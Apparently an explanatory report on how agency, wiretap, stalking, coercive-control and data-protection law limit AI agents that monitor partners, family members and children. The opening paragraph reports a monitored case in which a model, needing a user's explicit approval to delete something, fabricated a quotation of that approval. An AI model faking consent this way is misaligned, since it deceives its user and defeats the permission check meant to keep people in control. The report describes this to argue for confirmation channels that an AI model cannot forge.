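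The agent may have information that the man outside has threatened the user before, and it can act within seconds. A reviewer at a company sees only flagged material and may read it hours later. These advantages are a reason to let the agent wake the user at once and offer to place the call, but a much weaker reason to let it accuse anyone while she is able to answer.

Asking her first works only if the agent actually asks. In one case that Anthropic's monitoring caught, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic saw this kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Software that contacts the police should still take the user's confirmation directly from her, through a button or a spoken answer that the model can't produce.

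## What an agent owes people who are not its principal

Courts were deciding what people who act on someone else's behalf owe to third parties long before anyone built an AI agent. American judges often start from the Restatement of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It isn't a statute, and states can depart from it, but it is the closest thing to a shared rulebook.

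The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Its rules also cover the outsiders the agent deals with. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) point out that computer science's standard model of an agent leaves these people out.

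### The limits of loyalty

An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency (section 8.01 of the Restatement). For example, the agent may not take money from a third party through its position, act for the other side in a deal, or use the principal's confidential information for somebody else.

In *Disloyal Agents*, DeMott (2007) traces most disloyalty to either the agent's own interests or those of another principal the agent serves. In one example, a jockey secretly accepts $5,000 from a gambler for winning a race. The horse's owner also wants to win, but he may want the horse fresh for later races, and the payment could affect how hard the jockey rides. An AI company that earned a commission on home alarms would have a similar conflict. The company and a frightened user would both want her house to be safe, but the company would profit if its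 agent frightened her more.

Loyalty therefore requires an agent to put the principal's interests ahead of its own, but it doesn't permit the agent to wrong other people. Under section 8.09, an agent must stay within the authority the principal has given it and obey the principal's lawful instructions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) explains that this authority can't include anything the principal couldn't lawfully do in person. An agent who refuses to break the law is not disloyal, because the duty to obey covers only lawful instructions.

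Three other sections of the Restatement help decide whom an injured outsider can sue:

- **Section 7.01.** An agent who commits a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass or defamation) is personally liable to the victim, even if the principal ordered it.
- **Section 7.02.** An outsider can sue the agent in tort only for breaking a duty the agent owed to that outsider. Breaking a duty to the principal isn't enough.
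- **Section 7.05.** A principal is liable for harm caused by his own carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent.

### The investigator and the client's wife

Suppose a husband hires a private investigator to find out where his wife spends her afternoons. The investigator can usually follow her down a public street and photograph her entering a café. The husband then asks him to break into her studio and copy her diary. Since the husband has no right to do this himself, he can't authorize the investigator to do it. If the investigator goes ahead, the wife can sue him for trespass, and it's no defense that his client told him to. She can also sue her husband for ordering it.

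If the husband knowingly hired a man with a burglary conviction, his wife may have a claim against him for that choice, even if he never mentioned the studio.

If the investigator spends the week in a bar and reports that the wife was at home every afternoon, he has cheated the husband. The wife can't sue him for that, because he broke a duty he owed to her husband. But if he invents an affair, she can probably sue him for defamation, because he owes everyone a duty not to spread damaging lies about them.

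In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online information broker, to find out where a young woman named Amy Boyer worked. A subcontractor phoned her, lied about the reason for the call and got the address. Youens drove there, shot her dead and killed himself. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled that investigators and information brokers who sell a person's details to a client must take reasonable care not to expose that person to an unreasonable risk. The court considered stalking a foreseeable result of such sales.

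The same court thought a work address that anyone could observe wasn't private enough to support a claim for invasion of privacy. A person can therefore be owed some care even when the information about her isn't secret. The ruling binds only New Hampshire courts, but its reasoning applies easily to software that finds people.

### An AI agent in the investigator's place

The husband now gives the job to his personal AI agent, which can search the couple's photos and calendar instead of following his wife. The limit on its authority should be the same. He can let the agent read his own email, but he can't authorize it to read hers just because her password is saved on the family laptop.

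Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people entrusted with power can always use it for more purposes than they are supposed to. An AI agent has especially wide room to do so. A user who connects his mailbox so the agent can pay the electricity bill also gives it access to years of private emails from his sister.

Vague instructions create another problem, because a human agent's authority extends to whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although others charge $75 and $100. The assistant probably has the authority to do this, because the boss stressed the urgency and said nothing about price.

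The same test gives the wife little protection when her husband says "make sure she's safe", because it depends on what he would want, and a jealous man may want to know everything. Her wishes count only where the law gives her a right. Kolt notes that an agent must sometimes ask the principal to clarify an instruction. That would help here, because if the agent asks "Do you want me to check her location without telling her?", the husband at least has to admit that he wants this.

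The wife's position improves if she is a principal too. When an agent acts in a transaction between two of its principals, it must deal fairly with each, tell each that it also acts for the other, and disclose other facts that would reasonably affect their judgment. By analogy, an agent serving the whole family couldn't secretly report the wife's movements to her husband. A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but DeMott explains that open-ended consent given in advance is not effective. Ticking a box marked "family safety features" during setup would therefore be a poor substitute for agreeing to particular kinds of monitoring.

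However, some conflicts are too serious for one agent to serve both sides. DeMott describes an English law firm that acted for both the buyer and the seller of land. The buyer had recently left prison after a fraud conviction. Telling the seller about it would betray the buyer, but keeping quiet would fail the seller. A family agent that discovered the wife was planning to leave would be in the same position.

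### What lawyers owe the other side

Lawyers are also agents, and often fiercely partisan ones, but their profession limits what they may do for a client. Most American states base their rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under these rules, lawyers may not help a client commit a crime or fraud, though they may explain the legal consequences of a plan. They may not use tactics that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden a third person, or gather evidence in ways that violate that person's rights. They also may not order an investigator to do any of these things for them.

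Lawyers may not make false statements of material fact to people who aren't their clients, or pretend to be neutral when dealing with someone who has no lawyer. A household agent would break an equivalent rule if it sent the wife a message saying "Just checking you got home okay!" without telling her that her answer would go to her husband.

Lawyers must generally keep client confidences, but they may reveal them when they reasonably believe disclosure is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. Some states require disclosure in certain cases.

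An AI agent bound by similar rules could still do most of what the woman threatened by her former partner would need. It could save his messages, help her apply for a protective order and refuse to tell him where she is. Lawyers don't have to tell the other side facts that would hurt their clients, so an agent following their example could stay silent about such facts.

The rule against false statements fits her situation less well. If he asks whether she is home and her agent refuses to answer, he may take this as a yes, and a lie might be safer. The lawyers' rule makes sense in negotiations and lawsuits, where each side has to rely on what the other says. A man who has threatened to hurt a woman has no comparable claim to the truth about where she is. Developers should therefore adopt only some of the legal profession's rules.

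The way the legal profession enforces its rules may be more useful than the rules themselves. A lawyer who breaks a rule isn't automatically liable to the person on the other side but can still lose the right to practice, which gives outsiders some protection even when they can't claim damages. A regulator could protect people affected by AI agents in a similar way, by investigating patterns of complaints and requiring the company to change the product.

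### Who pays when software does the harm

Section 7.01 gives a human investigator a strong reason to stay out of the studio, but it doesn't apply to an AI agent. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a person or another entity that can have rights and obligations, and an AI agent currently isn't one. It also has no savings from which to pay damages, no license to lose and no fear of prison.

Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and penalties, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may not work well on AI. A bonus won't motivate software that doesn't value money. Training an agent to value its own money could backfire, because it would then have the kind of self-interest that the duty of loyalty is meant to control. Incentives also wouldn't fix the many failures that come from incompetence, such as an agent misreading a joke between a woman and her brother as a threat.

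The burden therefore falls on the user who gives the instructions, the developer who builds the system, and the deployer who offers it to the public. The developer and deployer are often the same company. The table compares the likely positions of all three with those in the investigator case.

| Possible defendant | If a human investigator breaks the law | If an AI agent does the same thing |
|---|---|---|
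| Whoever carried out the act | The investigator is personally liable | The software can't be sued or pay |
| Whoever gave the instruction | The client is liable if he ordered the act or was careless | The user may be liable on the same grounds, but may not have foreseen what the agent would do |
| The business behind it | A detective agency is liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work | The developer or deployer may be liable for carelessness or a defective product, though courts have settled little of this |

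How closely a principal controls an agent is a poor test of who should be liable for the agent's wrongs. Traditionally, closer control makes the principal more likely to be liable. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this rule would reward companies and users for letting AI run unsupervised. A husband could tell his agent to find out what his wife is hiding, avoid learning how it did so, and then blame the software. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who want something unethical done often state only the result they want and ignore the methods.

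Desai and Riedl describe an early case that suggests this excuse may not work. After an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a fare, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents told people. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. But that was a small dispute between a company and its customer, whereas a wife whose husband's agent spies on her may have no relationship with the agent's developer.

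Courts could treat the user like an employer, who is liable for torts an employee commits on the job even if the employer was careful. The American Law Institute also applies this rule when the employee works for free. If the agent read the wife's messages to keep her safe, the husband would have to pay, even if he had never imagined it would read them. That would be harsh on a user who gave a sensible instruction, and it might not help the wife much, because the damages may come out of the couple's joint savings if they are still married.

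For this reason, company liability probably matters more in homes than in business. The user should answer for what he orders and for warning signs he ignores. The developer or deployer should answer for careless design, since only the company can see and correct how the agent behaves across thousands of homes. Making companies pay for every harm regardless of fault would be riskier, because they might make their agents refuse any request that mentions a violent partner, including requests from victims.

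### How legal scholars would fill the gap

Many crimes and torts depend on intention, but an AI agent may not have any in the legal sense, and the husband may have intended only to keep his wife safe. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose 2024 essay Kolt cites, argue that the law can still impose liability by ascribing intentions to the AI or by holding people and companies to objective standards of conduct. They insist that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. If it would have been careless to give an investigator open-ended orders about the wife, giving them to an AI agent should count as equally careless. This approach is simple and fair, but it relies on victims finding out and going to court.

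O'Keefe and colleagues would rather prevent the agent from breaking the law. They contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when it suits the principal, like a drug smuggler who never speeds because he doesn't want the police to stop him. A henchman would have even less reason to obey the law in a home, because the wife won't sue if she doesn't know that the agent reads her mail.

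They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of legal persons. They write that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell someone was about to use it for murder, it would be reasonable to require it to retract its blade. One way they suggest handling the problem of intention is to ask whether the agent did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. By this test, an agent that sent the wife sixty messages in a night could count as harassing her whether or not it intended to.

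However, O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned with government and other high-stakes uses, and they leave open which laws law-following agents should obey. Scholars are still debating the idea. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than forty participants without trying to state a consensus. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines both the legal basis for giving AI duties without personhood and whether developers can make AI follow the law reliably. The technical question is at least as important, since a legal duty protects nobody if the agent ignores it whenever it conflicts with a goal.

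Desai and Riedl think it's a mistake to treat software as a human agent. They use agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for technical ways to meet that specification. A human agent can hide things from the principal, but developers can leave software little room to do so. In online shopping, the seller's systems also limit an AI agent, which can't complete a purchase unless the seller cooperates.

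That works for shops but not for the wife, because a seller knows that somebody wants to buy something and can turn the order down, while nobody asks her before the agent searches the family photos. Developers could give her some of the seller's power, for example by making her phone reject location requests from other people's agents unless she has approved them. *AI Agents and the Law* also recommends that alignment training teach agents to disclose to outsiders whom they work for. The recommendation is meant for online commerce, but it would be just as useful in a text message to a spouse.

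Kolt goes further and argues that loyalty to a single user is too narrow a goal. He wants AI agents to promote a wider range of interests and values, though he leaves open whose interests they should serve. This could endanger a woman hiding from a violent man. Her agent should give no weight to his wish to find her. It should still respect his legal rights, for example by not inventing accusations against him, but that is different from serving his interests. Agency law already makes this distinction, and developers should keep it.

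### When controlling behavior breaks no law

The main objection to relying on agency law is that it gives outsiders little protection. Section 7.02 lets the wife sue only if the agent broke a duty it owed to her, and much controlling behavior breaks no such duty. A man can ask his wife where she has been every hour, sulk until she shows him a receipt, and study a calendar that she shares with him. Acts like these often aren't torts, and a court that looks at them one by one may see an unpleasant marriage rather than a pattern of control.

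Even tracking may not be enough to win a privacy case. In *Villanova v. Innovative Investigations* (2011), a woman who suspected her husband of cheating followed an investigator's advice and put a GPS tracker in a car he drove. The husband sued the investigator for invading his privacy, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against him because there was no evidence that he had driven the car out of public view. Other laws may forbid what privacy torts allow, but agency law takes its limits from the rest of the law, including any gaps. Some of these gaps are old. For much of the twentieth century, many American states barred spouses from suing each other for torts, so courts had few chances to decide what spouses owe each other.

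A loyal agent doesn't have to do everything the law allows, even though the objection is right about lawsuits. A human agent can resign, although quitting may break a contract. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when the agent renounces it and the principal has notice. An investigator who begins to suspect that his client is a stalker can return the file and quit without betraying anyone. A developer can likewise build an agent that openly declines to send the husband's sixtieth message of the night and leaves him free to send it himself.

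An agent that won't help a husband find his wife should say so plainly. If it pretended to look for her and gave him a false location, it would deceive its own principal, and users in real danger would have reason to wonder whether it was deceiving them too. There may be exceptions when an open refusal would put somebody in immediate danger, for instance by revealing to a violent man that his wife has asked for help.

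A profession can also forbid tactics that the victim can't sue over, as the legal profession does. But lawyers' rule against burdening third persons wouldn't stop the worried man, because it applies only when a tactic has no other substantial purpose, and he can always say his purpose is her safety. Limits on particular methods, such as reading her private messages or impersonating her friends, would work better because they don't depend on his motives.

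There is a serious argument against going further than the law. O'Keefe and colleagues regard aligning AI with law as more legitimate than aligning it with a set of values. Legislators and courts answer to the public in ways that AI companies don't, and a company that decides which lawful requests are too controlling makes rules for millions of marriages. Those rules may also be wrong, for instance if they treat close contact between relatives as suspicious in families where everyone is happy with it.

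This is a good reason to keep the extra limits few, specific and public, but not to have none. The company has to decide anyway how the agent will respond to the husband's request, and an agent that helps with everything lawful also affects his wife, who had no say in the design.

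## Laws on recording, tracking and coercion within families

Laws on how adults may treat each other at home also limit what they may have an AI agent do. American law mostly restricts how people get information, for example by tapping a call or breaking into an account. The main English offense depends on how the behavior affected the other person. A new European Union offense depends on whether surveillance was likely to cause serious harm.

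### Recording conversations

The federal Wiretap Act (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023) makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a phone call, an email in transit or a private spoken conversation, or to get another person to do so. Knowingly using or disclosing the contents of an illegal recording is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

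The act makes an exception for people who record a conversation they are taking part in, or one in which a participant has consented beforehand, unless they do it to commit a crime or a tort. Under federal law, the woman whose former partner has threatened her can therefore record his calls to her. The worried man can record his own arguments with his partner, though not if he plans to blackmail her with the recording. He can't record her talking to her sister, because neither woman has agreed to it.

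Having the agent send only a summary wouldn't help him. Under the act's definitions in the U.S. Code (2011), a communication's contents include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning." If the agent deletes the audio and reports that she told her sister she was unhappy, it has still disclosed the contents of their conversation.

A protective motive carries a little legal weight. The Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, guidance for federal prosecutors, accepts that consent can be implied when someone intercepts communications for personal protection. But the interception must go no further than necessary, and at least one of the people communicating must have had notice of it. Recording two sisters with a microphone neither knows about fails the second condition, even if the person who installed it was frightened.

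States can be stricter. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Introduction to the Reporter's Recording Guide* lists about 11 states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, that mainly require everyone's consent. Oregon requires everyone's consent to record an in-person conversation but only one person's to record a phone call, and Nevada does the reverse. When a call crosses state lines, the Reporters Committee advises journalists to assume that the stricter law applies, and developers of household agents would be wise to do the same.

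The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) protects "confidential" communications, meaning those that any participant seems to want kept among the people present. It doesn't protect conversations that the participants could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record. A first offense can bring a fine of $2,500 per violation, imprisonment or both. An illegal recording is inadmissible except to prove that it was made illegally, though California has separate exceptions for some victims who record evidence of violence. If a man secretly records his partner for a custody case, he may therefore be unable to use the recording as evidence, although she could use it to prove that he broke the law.

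### Recording a husband or wife

Some American judges used to read an unwritten exception for married couples into the Wiretap Act. In *Simpson v. Simpson* (1974), a federal appeals court refused damages to a woman whose husband had tapped the phone in their home.

Most other courts rejected this reading, and in *Glazner v. Glazner* (2003) the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, abandoned it too. James Glazner had filed for divorce and put a recorder on the home phone, which taped his wife Elisabeth's calls without the consent of anyone on the line. The trial judge followed *Simpson* and ruled for him. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that Congress had protected "any person" and had not distinguished spouses from strangers.

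The court said four other federal appeals courts agreed with it. The top courts of Mississippi and South Carolina had disagreed, and another federal appeals court had found no violation on the facts of one case. The government has also charged at least one husband with intercepting his estranged wife's calls, and an appeals court rejected his claim to a marital exception in 1976 (*United States v. Jones*, OpenJurist).

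### Accounts and devices

The Wiretap Act can also cover email. Justia's *Epstein v. Epstein* (2016) summarizes a case in which a husband alleged that his wife had secretly set his email accounts to forward his messages to her. She had accused him of serial infidelity, and when he demanded her evidence in their divorce, she handed over emails he had sent to several women. A federal appeals court let his claim against her go ahead, although it doubted that Congress had expected anyone to use the law as a weapon in a divorce.

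Judge Richard Posner agreed with the result reluctantly. Courthouse News quotes him comparing Paula to a bounty hunter and asking why the law should protect a reputation that Barry didn't deserve. Many people will sympathize with him, but someone who searches a partner's mail can't learn whether the suspicion was justified without also reading messages from the partner's doctor and friends. *Couple Settles Wiretap Act Suit Over Email Snooping* (Jones, 2017) reports that the couple settled before a jury could hear the case.

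Barry had to show that Paula got the emails as they were being sent, because the Wiretap Act covers interception in transit. An agent that copies each new message to a jealous husband could break this law, while one that reads the same messages a week later would more likely raise questions under the Stored Communications Act. In *Jennings v. Jennings* (2012), a wife's daughter-in-law guessed the answers to the husband's security questions and read his emails about an affair. He lost his claim under the Stored Communications Act because South Carolina's Supreme Court ruled that opened emails left in his web account weren't in "electronic storage" as the act defines it. Other courts have read the definition more broadly.

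Laws against unauthorized computer access may fill the gap. In England and Wales, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes knowingly gaining unauthorized access to someone's data a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, even if the intruder damages nothing. In a home, it is difficult to determine what a partner authorized. If a woman gave her partner her password so he could print a boarding pass, she didn't obviously agree to let his AI agent read ten years of her mail.

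### Covert tracking and stalking

California makes it a crime to track someone with an electronic device attached to a vehicle or other movable thing, unless the vehicle's registered owner has consented. A husband who is the registered owner of the family car may therefore be able to track his wife's driving without breaking this particular law. An AI agent that works out where she was from photos and a shared calendar may also fall outside the law, because it doesn't use an attached device.

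Stalking laws are less tied to one method. The US federal offense requires a course of conduct and an intent such as to harass or intimidate. A man who sincerely wants to protect his partner can deny that intent. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 lists spying on a person and monitoring their email as examples of stalking, but the Act also provides a defense for conduct meant to prevent or detect crime. The UK Supreme Court limited that defense in *Hayes v. Willoughby* (2013), where a man had pursued fraud allegations against a businessman for years after the authorities found no basis for them. The court held that sincere suspicion isn't enough and that a person relying on the defense must have thought rationally about the evidence. A user whose AI agent keeps finding new "warning signs" could fail this test even if he believes all of them.

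Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on combating violence against women and domestic violence* (2024/1385) requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally and repeatedly or continuously uses technology to keep a person under surveillance, without consent or legal authorization, in order to track or monitor their movements and activities. The surveillance must be likely to cause serious harm. The preamble mentions stolen passwords, location apps and smart-home appliances. Because the offense isn't limited to a particular device, it could also cover using an AI agent to piece together someone's movements from photos.

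The preamble treats some monitoring as legitimate, such as parents checking on children or relatives watching the health of someone ill or elderly. Tracking a healthy adult partner is not among its examples. When deciding whether serious harm is likely, courts should ask whether the act would typically harm a victim, so prosecutors can act before the victim suffers that harm.

Member states must set a maximum sentence of at least a year for this offense, and may treat it as more serious when the victim is a current or former partner. They must also punish people who aid or abet it. That could apply to a friend who knowingly sets up the tracking, but probably not to a company that knows nothing about the user's plans. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1385* (2024), member states have until June 14, 2027, to make their laws comply. Denmark isn't taking part.

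### Controlling or coercive behavior in England and Wales

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* makes a pattern of control a crime even if no single act in it would be. Prosecutors must prove four things:

- The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved in a controlling or coercive way toward the victim.
- The two were "personally connected" at the time.
- The behavior had a serious effect on the victim.
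- The defendant knew or ought to have known that it would.

A "serious effect" means that the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially harmed her usual daily activities. The maximum sentence is five years.

The *Serious Crime Act 2015* originally applied its offense of controlling or coercive behavior to former partners and relatives only if they lived with the victim. That restriction ended on April 5, 2023, according to Odysseos (2023) in *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*. A man who keeps controlling a woman after she has moved out can now commit the offense.

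The defense in the *Serious Crime Act 2015* matters most to someone with a protective motive. The defendant must have believed he was acting in the victim's best interests, and his behavior must have been reasonable in all the circumstances. The Act's official notes call this a "limited defence" and say the reasonableness test is objective. They give the example of a carer who keeps a mentally ill spouse at home, or makes the spouse take medication, because the illness requires it.

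The defense doesn't cover behavior that makes the victim fear violence. In other cases, the defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the defense, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. This makes the defense stronger in court than its wording might suggest.

The worried man would probably pass the first part and fail the second. He may believe that knowing her location is good for her, but she is a healthy adult who hasn't agreed, and he can't name any danger. A husband whose wife has dementia and has twice got lost at night has a much better case for a location alert, though even he would struggle to justify having an agent read her letters.

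Section 76 fits secret monitoring less well. If a man's AI agent reads a woman's messages for a year and she never finds out, it may be hard to show that the monitoring caused her fear or distress. This becomes easier to show if he uses the messages to keep turning up where she has arranged to meet friends, since she may be frightened without knowing how he finds her.

The agent also makes it harder to decide what he ought to have known, which depends on what a reasonable person with the same information would have realized. His agent's log may show that she has stopped seeing her friends, but section 76 doesn't settle whether he "possesses" information in a log he has never opened. If courts decide that he doesn't, users will have a reason not to read their logs.

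Parents and others responsible for a child under 16 can't commit this offense against that child, though child-cruelty laws still apply. Section 76 therefore doesn't cover the parent of the 15-year-old until the teenager turns 16.

### The household exemption and the Ryneš case

EU data protection law doesn't apply when people handle personal data in a "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who keeps an address book would need a legal basis for it.

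The leading case on where this exemption ends is *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), decided by the EU's top court, the CJEU. Unknown attackers had targeted Ryneš and his family for several years and repeatedly broken their windows. In October 2007 he put a fixed camera under the eaves of his house. It had no sound or live view, and recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. Within two days somebody shot out a window with a catapult, and the recording made it possible to identify two suspects.

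One of the suspects then asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was legal. The office found that Ryneš had broken the law by recording people without their consent, failing to inform them and failing to report the system. The CJEU agreed that the exemption didn't cover him, because a camera that films even part of a public space is directed outside the home. But it added that authorities could take into account his legitimate interest in protecting his family's lives, health and property. The ruling doesn't prohibit such cameras, but people who point them at the street have to follow data protection rules.

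Those rules can allow the threatened woman to film her own front door. But while a passerby whom the doorbell records for three seconds has data protection rights against the camera's owner, a woman whose partner records her all evening inside their home may have none against him. She could argue that the exemption shouldn't apply. The CJEU accepted that letters and address books may "incidentally" concern other people's private lives, whereas a nightly report on her movements is directly about her. Her email account is also part of her private sphere, not his.

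She has a stronger position against the company. The exemption covers only individuals, and the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation, the current law, states that the Regulation still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing. If an agent sends her voice to a developer's servers, the developer can't rely on its customer's exemption.

### Action against companies that sell spyware

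The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has focused on sellers of monitoring apps. In 2019 it settled a case against Retina-X, which sold three such apps. The company could sell them again only if it took steps to ensure that customers used them legitimately, for instance to monitor a child, or an adult who had consented in writing.

Two years later the FTC went further and banned a stalkerware company, the maker of SpyFone, for the first time, according to Associated Press' *FTC orders company to quit surveillance app business* (2021). The company marketed its software for monitoring children and employees but, according to the FTC, did too little to keep out stalkers and abusers. Buyers could secretly see a person's photos, texts and location, and could send texts in that person's name. One version could turn on the phone's microphone remotely. According to a later FTC order, the app appeared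 in the phone's settings as "System Service".

The company also protected the stolen information badly. In August 2018 an intruder gained access to data on about 2,200 people. The company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to the FTC, the final order banned them from the surveillance business and required them to delete the illegally collected data and notify the owners of monitored phones. Zuckerman asked the agency to lift or loosen the order in 2025. EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO’s Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025) reports that the agency refused that December, partly because he had failed to comply fully for a time.

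The developer of a general-purpose agent would be harder to hold liable than a seller of spyware. Federal law also makes it a crime to sell devices that are "primarily useful" for secret interception, but an assistant with many ordinary uses clearly doesn't fit that description. The FTC's argument against SpyFone could apply more broadly, because the agency faulted the company for selling secret monitoring without taking reasonable steps to ensure lawful use. A developer that advertised its agent as a way to keep track of family members and then ignored reports of stalking would be in a similar position.

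### A quarrel under two legal systems

Suppose the worried man puts an always-listening agent in the kitchen and asks it to tell him if anything seems wrong. His partner doesn't know that it transcribes what it hears. Ten minutes after they quarrel about money, the agent sends him a summary, including that she feels trapped and that her sister has a spare room.

He probably hasn't broken federal law, because he took part in the quarrel. But in California he has probably broken state law, since she didn't consent and two people arguing in their own kitchen would expect privacy. He might argue that the agent kept only text, so it never "recorded" her. That argument seems weak, because the text came from a microphone he had installed to listen to them.

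Suppose he then storms out and she phones her sister while the agent keeps transcribing. Nobody in the conversation has agreed to the transcription, so he may also have committed a federal crime. He could deny that he intended to capture her calls, though he chose to leave the microphone on. A developer could avoid the problem by making the agent stop transcribing when he leaves the room.

English law treats the same evening differently. The main interception offense covers calls and messages passing through a network, not speech in a kitchen, and there is no general crime of recording your own quarrel. One evening also isn't enough for the section 76 offense of controlling or coercive behavior, which requires a pattern. But he may well be guilty of that offense if he reads the summaries back to her every night for four months, and she stops phoning her sister and gives up her evening class.

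No published ruling appears to deal with a household agent like this one, so the table gives likely readings of the laws.

| What happens | California | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| The agent secretly records one quarrel | Probably a state crime | Probably no crime |
| She knows the agent is always listening | Possibly no crime | Probably no crime |
| It secretly records her call to her sister | Probably a state and federal crime | Possibly harassment or stalking if repeated |
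| He confronts her with summaries for months | More recording offenses if she didn't know, and grounds for a restraining order | Probably a section 76 offense if the effect on her is serious |

California's family courts can issue the restraining order because they can treat coercive control, including monitoring a partner's communications, as domestic abuse. The second row is troubling because telling her about the microphone may make the recording lawful, even though she could refuse it only by not talking in her own kitchen.

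### When someone agrees under pressure

Constant location sharing raises the same problem. Caitlin, whose partner tracked her through Life360, had agreed to share her location. Article 6 of the EU directive applies only to surveillance without consent, and it leaves unclear whether consent given out of fear counts. Section 76 fits her case better because it doesn't mention consent. If her partner made her fear violence on at least two occasions, his behavior would count as having a serious effect on her, and he couldn't use the best-interests defense.

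Many relationships are less clear. A woman may share her location all day because her partner sulks for an evening whenever she turns it off. She isn't afraid of him, and she still goes to work and sees her friends. He hasn't intercepted anything or attached a tracker to her car, and her distress may not be serious enough for section 76. His behavior is probably lawful in all three legal systems, even if she wants to stop sharing and doesn't feel free to. Making it a crime would require the police to judge how much sulking amounts to coercion, and they would often be wrong.

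Leaving such an arrangement can also be risky. The US Safe Connections Act of 2022 lets abuse survivors remove their phone lines from a family plan. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that the phone company may contact the account owner about the request, and an abuser could learn from this that his partner is preparing to leave. IAPP also interviewed a woman named Katherine, who proved in court that her husband had abused her through technology. The judge still refused her a protective order because her husband hadn't been physically violent.

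## How far parents and carers may monitor those they protect

Unlike the worried man, the parent who asks an agent to monitor a 15-year-old's messages and location is legally responsible for the child and has legal authority to act on that responsibility. Children may also lack the judgment to protect themselves. A seven-year-old can't tell whether the friendly player in a game chat is another seven-year-old, and her father doesn't need her permission to find out. Parenthood is therefore the strongest case for letting an agent monitor one person at another's request, though the case is much stronger for a seven-year-old than for a teenager.

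### Authority that shrinks with age

American courts treat parents' control over their children's upbringing as a constitutional right, which the Supreme Court reaffirmed in *Troxel v. Granville* (2000). English judges have said more about how that control diminishes as a child grows up. In *Hewer v Bryant* (1970), Lord Denning wrote that a parent's right "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice". The House of Lords took the same view in the *Gillick* case of 1985. It rejected a mother's challenge to guidance that allowed doctors to give girls under 16 contraceptive advice without telling their parents, and held that a child who understands a medical decision well enough can make it herself. The ruling didn't address phones, but a girl's right to see a doctor in confidence is of little use if her father's AI agent reads the appointment reminder.

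The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child ties parents' guidance to the child's "evolving capacities". The committee that oversees the convention applied this to digital life in General Comment 25 (2021). It says parents' monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's growing abilities, and warns that careless tracking may stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive. It also opposes digital surveillance of children that is routine, indiscriminate or done without their knowledge, and asks for the least intrusive means that would serve the purpose. General comments guide governments but don't bind them, and the United States has never ratified the convention.

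COPPA, the main US law on children's online privacy, requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025) points out that this age limit leaves older teenagers largely unprotected. COPPA also restricts only companies, so it wouldn't help a child of any age who objected to a parent's monitoring.

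Families don't necessarily monitor less as children grow up. *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances* (Boele, Bülow and Keijsers, 2026) surveyed 525 Dutch parents, each with one child aged 11 to 18. Parents checked the school results of younger children more often, but they checked the location of older ones slightly more often, even though they had less legal authority over them. This is probably because older teenagers go out more, which gives parents more reason to worry.

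### Consenting to a recording for a child

Federal wiretap law lets someone record a call if one participant agrees. Some American courts allow a parent to agree on a child's behalf, which they call vicarious consent. The leading case is *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), in which a divorced mother had taped her 14-year-old daughter's calls with the girl's father and stepmother. She said she was worried about the pressure they were putting on her daughter. The federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee accepted the doctrine, provided the parent believes in good faith, and on objectively reasonable grounds, that the recording is necessary and in the child's best interests. Because the mother's motive was in dispute, the court ruled that she couldn't win without a trial.

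The doctrine is easiest to defend when the child is young and the danger is immediate. In *People v. Badalamenti* (2016), a father phoned his five-year-old son's mother, heard her boyfriend threatening to beat the boy, and recorded it. New York's highest court let prosecutors use the recording, though three of its seven judges disagreed.

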